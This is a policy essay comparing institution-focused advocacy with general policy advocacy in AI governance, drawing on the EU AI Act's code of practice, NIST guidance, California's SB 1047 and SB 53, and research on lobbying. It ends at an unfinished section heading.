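# Influencing AI governance through institutions, compared with general policy advocacy

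## What is institution-focused advocacy?

AI governance is the set of laws, official guidance, technical standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures write the laws, and government agencies, standards committees and AI companies produce much of the rest. They fill in the detail after a law passes and sometimes act where no law exists. In institution-focused advocacy, outsiders such as charities, academics and trade associations try to change what one of these agencies, committees or companies does. General policy advocacy works through legislators and voters to change laws, elections or public opinion.

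The Effective Institutions Project, a non-profit that compares powerful organisations as targets for reform, defines an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually with a legal entity around it. A ministry, a standards committee and a company all fit this definition, but "the media" and "the public" do not, because no single body makes decisions for them. An institution-focused strategy is therefore an attempt to change the decisions, staff, powers or procedures of one named institution.

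Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, did this kind of work when the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and shows providers of AI models how to meet their legal duties. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by Partnership on AI, comments on the draft and supports a requirement for outside experts to evaluate some models.

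ControlAI, a campaign group, is a good example of general policy advocacy. It has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers on the risks of advanced AI, according to Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), who has compared the two styles of work. This counts as general advocacy, even though ControlAI calls its campaign the "Direct Institutional Plan" and a parliament is an institution in the ordinary sense, because lawmakers answer to voters and make rules for a whole country. Partnership on AI, by contrast, was trying to change one text written by one group of drafters.

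### The main bodies

In the European Union:

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, issues guidelines and enforces some of the rules itself.
- The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt the laws.
- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.
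- The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write technical standards for the EU AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21.

In the United States:

- Congress passes federal statutes and sets the agencies' budgets.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and helps industry write voluntary standards.
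- NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* evaluates AI models for security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI, and the centre's earlier names were CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute.

### One requirement, from statute to company procedure

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. EU law requires this testing for the most advanced models. The people in charge of the requirement change as it develops from half a sentence of law into a company's internal routine.

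The European Parliament and the Council adopted the EU AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The article doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how hard testers must try or how long they must spend. While the Act was being negotiated, anyone who wanted different wording had to persuade politicians or national governments, which is general policy advocacy.

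The European Commission can fill some of the gaps on its own authority by issuing guidelines, which define, for instance, who counts as a provider. Its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that a firm modifying someone else's model does not automatically take on all of a provider's duties.

The harder questions about testing went to the code of practice, where more people could take part, though not on equal terms. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". In practice, the European Commission (2024) invited all of these groups to apply, giving them about a month, until 25 August. Independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, led nine months of drafting with several rounds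 of feedback. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the finished code was adequate.

The result, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is far more specific than the statute. Companies that sign it must examine four dangers in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
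- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant malicious users could, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to or safer than an accepted reference model, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

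Providers can rely on the code until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that providers can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. No such standard exists yet for this duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation, JTC 21's current work concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes systems for screening job applicants.

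International committees are further along with testing itself. In April 2025, ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, registered a joint project on red teaming, or adversarial testing (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its planned scope runs from selecting attacks to documenting the findings. National standards bodies send experts to these committees and vote on the drafts, so an outsider usually takes part by joining a committee in their own country. In Germany, the responsible group is the trustworthiness committee of DIN, the national standards body (DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, 2025). Organisations can also contribute technical material. For example, MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is working on a companion standard for testing generative AI.

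A company that signs the code must write its own safety framework. It chooses the points in development at which it will run lighter tests, defines the levels of risk it will accept, and determines whether a model has passed. It must justify these choices and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Outsiders take part largely on the company's terms, as evaluators it selects. The framework must also describe whether and how governments or other external actors influence the decision to release a model, though a company could comply by explaining that they have no influence.

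Developers carry out the same instruction in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with the code's requirement on drawing out a model's abilities. It covers details such as how much computing time a model gets to attempt a task, which can determine whether a dangerous ability shows up.

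**Enforcement.** The agency, here the AI Office, then takes over again to enforce the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model when a company has provided insufficient information, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two ways for people outside the Office to contribute: a panel of 60 independent scientists who support enforcement, and a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations.

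The American route has fewer compulsory steps. NIST has published a CAISSI draft on measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task. Anyone may comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, and the agency decides what to do with the comments. Developers remain free to ignore the finished guidance, unlike the binding rules that a US agency makes from a statute through rulemaking. The process also differs from a request for information (RFI), in which an agency asks the public for evidence and may never draft anything.

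### Three aims

An advocate who has picked an institution still has to choose what to change about it. The narrowest aim is to influence a single decision. For example, SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, used its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) to send the US AI Safety Institute its views on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. Such work has a clear object and a deadline, but it has to start again when the next draft appears.

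Other advocates try to change who decides and with what resources. In July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code finished their work and published a statement asking the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment for technical specialists, and cited the UK's AI Security Institute as the model. These changes would have affected who reads the companies' reports and how much of them those readers could check, without changing the text of the code.

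The value of making an institution more capable depends on what it uses that capability for. The Effective Institutions Project warns that better decision-making can help an institution reach its own goals at everyone else's expense. This concern is greatest under regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The remaining aim is to change the procedure, meaning when a question comes up, who hears it and what they must consider. The same group of experts asked for a regular review of the safety chapter, for example every two years, with a separate route for emergency updates. A change of procedure can also shift influence between people without any debate on the substance. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to hand six badly delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active in the work. This was meant to speed up the drafts,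 but it also gave newcomers to the committee less chance of shaping them.

These aims can overlap in one campaign. Faster hiring, for example, is a procedural reform meant to bring in better staff. The distinction is still useful because a group that wins a sentence in a guidance document has to campaign again for the next one, while a group that wins a permanent review process does not.

### Inside and outside advocacy

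Inside advocacy means persuading decision-makers through direct access, while outside advocacy means pressing them through public attention, such as newspaper articles, open letters, demonstrations and videos. Charbel has done both and estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to the public, consisting of private memos and letters to individual policymakers. Inside advocates tend to choose cautious language and accept small improvements. Outside advocates can speak more freely about their fears and often judge their work by press mentions and audience size.

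Charbel calls the newcomer's approach to direct access "the bazooka". The advocate arrives with prepared talking points and delivers all of them, assuming there will be no second meeting. The alternative is to find out what the official is working on that month and help with it, even if the subject is not the advocate's main concern. An official who comes to trust the advocate may later ask for advice on the question the advocate cares about. Charbel acknowledges that an advocate who is always useful and never unwelcome risks becoming a sycophant. One critic of the essay added that bad advice goes uncorrected because nobody outside the room can see it.

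"Inside" and "outside" describe the method of persuasion, while "institution-focused" and "general" describe whose decision the advocate wants to change. Either method can be used for either kind of advocacy. For example, ControlAI seeks legislation by briefing decision-makers directly, and a public campaign can target a single company.

### Binding and voluntary rules

A binding rule is one that an authority can enforce. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), providers who break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary commitment, by contrast, is a company's public promise that no law obliges it to keep. If the company drops the promise, critics can complain and customers can leave, but a regulator may have nothing to enforce.

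Many of the documents that advocates try to influence fall between these two. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objecting that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta is still bound by the Act, and a provider that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means, without the legal certainty that signatories get. The wording of a voluntary code can therefore have considerable influence when a binding duty supports it. NIST guidance, which developers adopt if they choose, has no such support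 unless a statute, a contract or a government purchasing rule refers to it.

### Where the two approaches overlap

Few campaigns are purely institution-focused or purely general policy advocacy, because laws create institutions and institutions decide what laws mean in practice. For example, in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, without needing a vote in Congress. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and write its tasks into statute. Anyone lobbying for that bill is doing general policy advocacy, since legislators make the decision, but their goal is to give an institution a firmer legal basis.

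The two approaches also overlap when public pressure falls on a single company. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of testing practices contains no requests to legislators, but it names eight developers and lets journalists, customers and the companies' own employees see which of them report less than their rivals.

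## What does general policy advocacy achieve?

Most attempts to change US federal policy have not succeeded after four years, but those that succeed usually bring large changes. The best evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates that Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, pays social workers in nursing facilities. The research is older than today's AI industry. In California, a strong AI bill failed in 2024, which fits the pattern, but the law that followed a year later was a compromise rather than a large change.

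### How often policy changes

Studies of lobbying tend to pick famous disputes, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. Baumgartner and colleagues instead chose organisations at random from official lobbying reports, giving the busiest ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the most recent federal issue they had dealt with. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and grouped the people involved in each issue into "sides" according to the outcome they wanted.

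Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. The researchers classed 27 of the 40 changes as significant and 13 as modest. Campaigns were also long. On 62 issues, advocates began work before the two years in which the researchers first studied the issue and continued afterward.

These numbers measure how often policy changes, not how much advocacy achieves. Some of the changes might have happened without lobbying. The most common goal among the 214 sides was to keep existing policy, so when nothing changed, at least one side had usually got what it wanted.

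Money had less effect than many people would expect. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money, campaign donations or members, won between 45% and 56% of the time. One reason is that a well-funded campaign provokes well-funded opponents. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, so they win and lose together. For example, telephone companies funded an unsuccessful campaign against a 3% excise tax and recruited consumer groups to give it a more sympathetic public face.

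Money still matters. Existing policy already reflects wealthy groups' earlier victories, which those groups now only have to defend. Money also seemed to help when one side had far more of it than the other, though this happened on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy with a large advantage kept it in place on six of seven issues, while challengers with a large advantage saw policy change on five of twelve.

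The White House made a bigger difference. In the study's statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of success after two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them. Part of this gap may arise because presidents choose fights they expect to win. Even so, an advocate with a limited budget has good reason to learn the administration's position before starting a campaign in Congress.

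Baumgartner and colleagues mostly interviewed lobbyists who dealt with Congress, so they probably missed many issues that an agency settled by itself. Their figures are a baseline for general policy advocacy, but they can't show whether institution-focused work succeeds more often.

### Blocking a law is easier than passing one

Other research also finds that defenders have the advantage. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* applies some of it to AI and reports Mahoney's comparison of how lobbyists fared on different kinds of issue. Among US advocates defending existing policy, 81% reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. Lobbyists fully achieved their goals 60% of the time on niche issues, but only 7% of the time on issues affecting the whole system. The sample was small, and the lobbyists judged their own success.

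Opponents can often win before legislators vote, by keeping a bill off the agenda. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when organisations lobbied against them. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it didn't win over members of the committees that considered the bills.

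The same imbalance appears in research on the Waxman–Markey bill, a failed attempt to limit US greenhouse gas emissions. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports an estimate by Ashwin Rode and a co-author that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Firms that expected to gain from the bill spent more in total, but those that expected to lose influenced the odds more. The researchers had to forecast the bill's effect on each firm's value and then infer lobbying's effect with a mathematical model, so the exact percentages depend on that model.

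Experiments test this more directly, and they offer little evidence that lobbying works. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with lobbyists to give policy information to randomly chosen state legislators. In the first of four experiments, an advocate for military veterans briefed legislators face to face about bills that would benefit veterans. Legislators endorsed 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, compared with 16.3% of bills in the group that got no briefing, a difference that could be due to chance.

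When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, they endorsed 26.7% of the bills. Adjusting for chance differences between the bills reduced this effect to about four percentage points. Legislators appear to be more cautious about information from a lobbyist than from a colleague with nothing to gain. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators about funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. The information made no detectable difference there either.

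These experiments don't rule out other kinds of influence. The lobbyists were promoting proposals that somebody had already drafted, and a tweet is a weak sign of support. *Informational Lobbying*, a research review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 85% confidence to the claim that lobbying by providing information can shift policy, and 70% to the claim that a dollar spent opposing a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent supporting one. Both figures are personal judgements about a mixed body of research.

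Groups seeking new AI safety duties therefore start at a disadvantage to companies that want to avoid them. California's experience shows that this disadvantage isn't always decisive.

### California's two bills

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down, and to assess its risks before releasing it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

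The technology industry lobbied intensely against the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Opinion on the bill did not divide along the usual political lines. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat from the state, criticised it (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*). The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Its supporters had won over the legislature, but they also needed the governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

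In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on voluntary guidance as a good example. An institution's work can therefore be used to argue for delaying a law. But Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe, accepted that California might have to act without Congress, and promised to work with the legislature on a new approach. The message doesn't show how much the industry's lobbying influenced him.

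**The expert report.** The same month, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to write a report on governing AI. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 feedback submissions, and finished the report in June. The final version has a chapter on the criticisms they received and the changes they made.

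*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it addressed both of Newsom's main objections. It argued that policymakers should use evidence from simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as from harms that have already happened. It called size thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to provide a way of updating them. It also favoured more transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The report gave outsiders a chance to do institution-focused work in the middle of a legislative campaign, because they could try to persuade one small group of writers.

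Wiener's next bill, SB 53, borrowed heavily from the report. According to a California Legislature analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the working group in its opening findings and repeats one of the report's principles word for word. Another of the report's principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the key tools for transparency. The law's version leaves out third-party evaluations, and the final law doesn't require them.

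Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that the bill then passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

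The table compares the two bills. The penalties for SB 1047 come from the law firm Pillsbury's analysis of the bill as it stood at the time.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Not required; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
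| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the idea that developers of the most powerful models should have to tell the public about their safety work. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If employees who assess or manage these risks warn the authorities about a serious danger, developers can't punish them for it. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. The law's main achievement was therefore to make an existing practice enforceable and extend it to companies that had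 disclosed less. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically for frontier AI, and reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

Soon after the veto, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the first campaign had done lasting damage, because its opponents had learned to work together and would probably be more effective next time. He suggested that advocates might have done better to build up government AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance. However, the next bill passed within a year and with fewer votes against it, although its supporters had given up the audits and the ban.

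The first bill seems to have helped by making the governor state his objections publicly and commit to finding an alternative. The report, written by experts he had chosen, then gave lawmakers an answer to those objections. But this is a single case, and nobody can know whether a modest transparency bill would have passed in 2024 without the fight over the first bill.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

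Congress could undo California's work through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

Safety groups usually have to push for new AI policy, but when they oppose federal pre-emption of state AI laws, they are defending existing policy. States can already pass such laws, so those who want to override them have to win a vote in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

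The question returned when senators began working on a federal framework for AI. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations set out what they wanted from it:

- safety standards for advanced AI that the government sets and can enforce
- mandatory, independent audits of AI models
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to pass stricter rules

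The groups ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They cited a series of AI incidents that summer and whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that companies' voluntary transparency promises were not enough. Their demand for audits resembles one of the provisions California had dropped, but at the federal level.

The week before, another coalition of more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had made a much smaller request, asking the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). This was institution-focused advocacy, because officials could release the document without asking Congress. The request to the Senate would achieve far more if it succeeded, but it needs majorities in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. The White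 House moved faster, with a voluntary accord that AI companies signed on 29 September.

### Did AI matter in the 2026 elections?

Advocates can also try to change who makes the laws. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, wealthy groups on both sides of the AI debate spent money on congressional campaigns. Hillier predicted that both sides would struggle to get most of what they wanted from Congress, because AI is a broad, controversial subject that attracts much public attention. He thought the industry's side had the advantage, since it was defending light regulation and had the White House's support.

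Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

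These accounts are compatible, because candidates can talk about an issue a lot without it changing who wins. The campaign groups' records are harder to interpret. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so a successful candidate may have owed little to the donor. A strong national result for one party also improves the record of any group that supported its candidates. To show that the spending worked, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it.

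Spending totals can't show what general policy advocacy achieves either. Furnas, LaPira and Brock (2025) found in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* that few organisations both lobby and make campaign contributions, so campaign spending is a poor guide to who is lobbying Congress. Official US lobbying disclosures leave out the cost of mobilising the public, testifying at hearings and filing formal comments on an agency's proposed rules, as Baumgartner and colleagues explain. A total for AI lobbying based on those disclosures would therefore miss much general advocacy, and also some of the institution-focused work that people might want to compare it with.

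The disclosures do show that corporations can more easily afford a permanent presence in Washington than citizens' groups can. Among the major participants in the 98 issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied, corporations reported spending about $1 million each on lobbying, while citizens' groups reported less than $180,000. Citizens' groups could still compete when they had allies. On the 16 issues where they formed a coalition with unions or professional associations against business interests, business won nine times and the coalition seven.

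Transformer concluded that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If he opposes a bill, its supporters will face the situation that Baumgartner and colleagues found hardest for challengers. They could accept a weaker bill, as supporters in California did, or wait for another president.

### What only a law can do

An institution can write guidance and ask companies to follow it, but it usually can't give itself the power to compel them. SB 53 applies to every frontier developer within California's jurisdiction, whether or not the developer supports the law, and the state's attorney general can take violators to court. The law also gives employees rights against their employer. If an employee shows that the company punished them partly because of a protected warning, the company must prove that it would have done the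 same without the warning. A company could promise similar protections, but it could also withdraw them.

Laws also give public bodies new powers. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks that large developers find when they use their models internally. Without the law, the office could only ask for this information, and developers could refuse.

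Legislators also have to provide money, and passing a law doesn't guarantee that they will. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature separately funds it. Advocates who stop work when the governor signs a bill may find that part of it never takes effect.

A decision by the executive branch can come sooner than a law, but it can also be reversed sooner. In one of Baumgartner and colleagues' cases, the US Interior Department restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry lobbied Congress to overturn the policy and won only a small exemption. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees at the department rescinded the restriction without a new law. Legislation is harder to reverse, although a later Congress can repeal it or cut its funding.

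Even a detailed law leaves important choices to companies, standards bodies and agencies. SB 53 requires large developers to define for themselves the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, which other bodies write. The Office of Emergency Services decides how companies report incidents and whether a federal rule is strict enough to replace the state's. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but the legislature must approve any change.

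A developer could set its own danger threshold too high, follow its framework and still comply with SB 53. Advocates who want a lower threshold can return to the legislature or try to persuade the developer and the committees whose standards it uses.

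## How does AI policy differ from other policy areas?

Most of the features that make AI hard to govern also appear in finance, medicine, chemicals or nuclear power, although some are stronger in AI. The main exception is that company leaders, researchers and politicians disagree about whether advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe, and no trial or accident record can yet settle the question. Almost all the research on this comes from the United States, and its findings about party politics may not apply in Europe.

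### The speed of technical change

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent several months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic using AI in its own research. AI can't yet train a better successor by itself, a step known as recursive self-improvement.

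Laws take years to adopt and enforce. The EU could not enforce its AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after adopting the Act. Some people in AI safety have given up on policy because they fear that recursive self-improvement could arrive as soon as summer 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this premature in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. About two weeks after METR published its report, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, but it has not yet made them law.

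Internet platforms also changed faster than the law. Congress debated social media after the 2016 election but never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. The journalist Casey Newton makes this comparison in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Congress had a decade to act, so the speed of the technology can't have been the only obstacle.

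Procedure also slows agencies down. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how US rulemaking has accumulated so many steps that agencies often avoid it and issue informal guidance instead. This happens in every field, but rules about AI go out of date sooner. Advocates working on AI therefore have more reason to ask who can update a rule, and to take part when an agency drafts guidance.

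### Evidence held by the companies

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the report, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers. Irwin and colleagues report that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

Like AI developers, drug companies know more about their products than regulators do, and they run most of the trials themselves. But US law requires drug companies to submit the results before they sell a new drug, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse approval. AI developers face no equivalent federal requirement.

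Governments have also been vague about what they want AI developers to disclose. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT listed 100 facts that a developer could disclose about a model, and compared the list with six government laws, codes and proposals. *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, a spring 2024 essay by some of the Princeton researchers in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports that the six documents together required 43 of the facts, and the EU AI Act alone required 30. The documents often didn't specify how developers should report numbers or test results.

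For an advocate, access to evidence can matter as much as technical skill. An expert who sees only the published version of a safety report can't tell an agency whether the company left out something important. There is public support for giving outsiders a larger role. In a poll for Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, ahead of the government and the AI industry.

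### A few leading companies

An advocate can learn what most of the leading American AI developers think by talking to a handful of companies, and a change at one of them can affect a large share of the most advanced models. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business) were all calling for slower development.

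Banking has a similar structure. International regulators keep a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and these banks must meet extra requirements. The EU AI Act similarly places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk".

Concentration also makes people suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Basu reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow themselves down if they were really worried. Trump's allies among technology investors see the companies' warnings as a way for the biggest companies to lock in favourable rules. Their suspicion is reasonable, since regulatory capture is a familiar problem. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and only a rule that covers all of them removes that risk.

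Such a rule may not cover everyone for long. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse as well as try to make the leading companies' models safe.

### One technology in every sector

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 gave 150 tasks to more than 50 federal agencies, according to *AI as Normal Technology*. State legislatures have dealt with an equally wide range of uses. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied state laws on software that helps employers choose job applicants, insurers set prices, police recognise faces and courts decide whether to release defendants before trial.

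Chemicals are a better parallel for AI than drugs are, because the same solvent can turn up in a factory, a tin of paint and a food wrapper. Governments have separate rules to protect workers, consumers and food, as well as general laws about the substance itself. The EU AI Act likewise has one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

An advocate can choose the sector in which to raise a problem, but a victory in one sector doesn't automatically extend to others. A rule that stops insurers from using a biased model doesn't help a job applicant rejected by an employer using the same kind of model.

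### Rivalry between states

Basu summarises Trump's approach to AI as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". Many voters share the concern about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might fall behind as a result, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

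The United States and the Soviet Union had a more dangerous rivalry over nuclear weapons than countries now have over AI, yet they signed treaties to limit those weapons. An agreement on AI would be harder to check, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. But the US government also regulated the safety of the country's nuclear power stations in those decades, which shows that rivalry doesn't prevent a country from making safety rules at home.

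The China argument is strongest against proposals to slow development. It is weaker against a requirement to test models and report the results, which adds little delay. It can even help an advocate. According to Irwin and colleagues, some Democrats who want independent audits of AI companies also want to limit chip exports to foreign adversaries. Politicians who care mainly about China may support the export limits.

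### Disagreement about the risks

In most industries, companies play down the dangers of their products and the government presses them to do more. But in September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies asked for federal legislation, and President Trump called the criticism of AI a "SICK conspiracy". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that 17% of Trump's voters thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, the same share as among people who had voted for his opponent, Kamala Harris.

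People who disagree about the dangers of AI usually disagree about what to do. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, describes how the choice of strategy depends on views about how AI will develop, how soon, and how it could cause harm. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years may want a pause, while someone who expects slower change may prefer to spend money on enforcing discrimination law.

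Experts have also argued for decades about the dangers of nuclear power, such as the effects of low doses of radiation, but they can study thousands of reactor-years of operation and several serious accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a safe year with today's models is weak evidence that the next ones will be safe. The California expert report recommended simulations and adversarial testing as partial substitutes for such a record.

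Advocates can respond to disagreement about the size of AI's risks by asking for measures that don't depend on resolving it. Incident reports, for example, are useful to a regulator whether the risks turn out to be large or small, while a ban on training more advanced models makes sense only to people who already believe the danger is great.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

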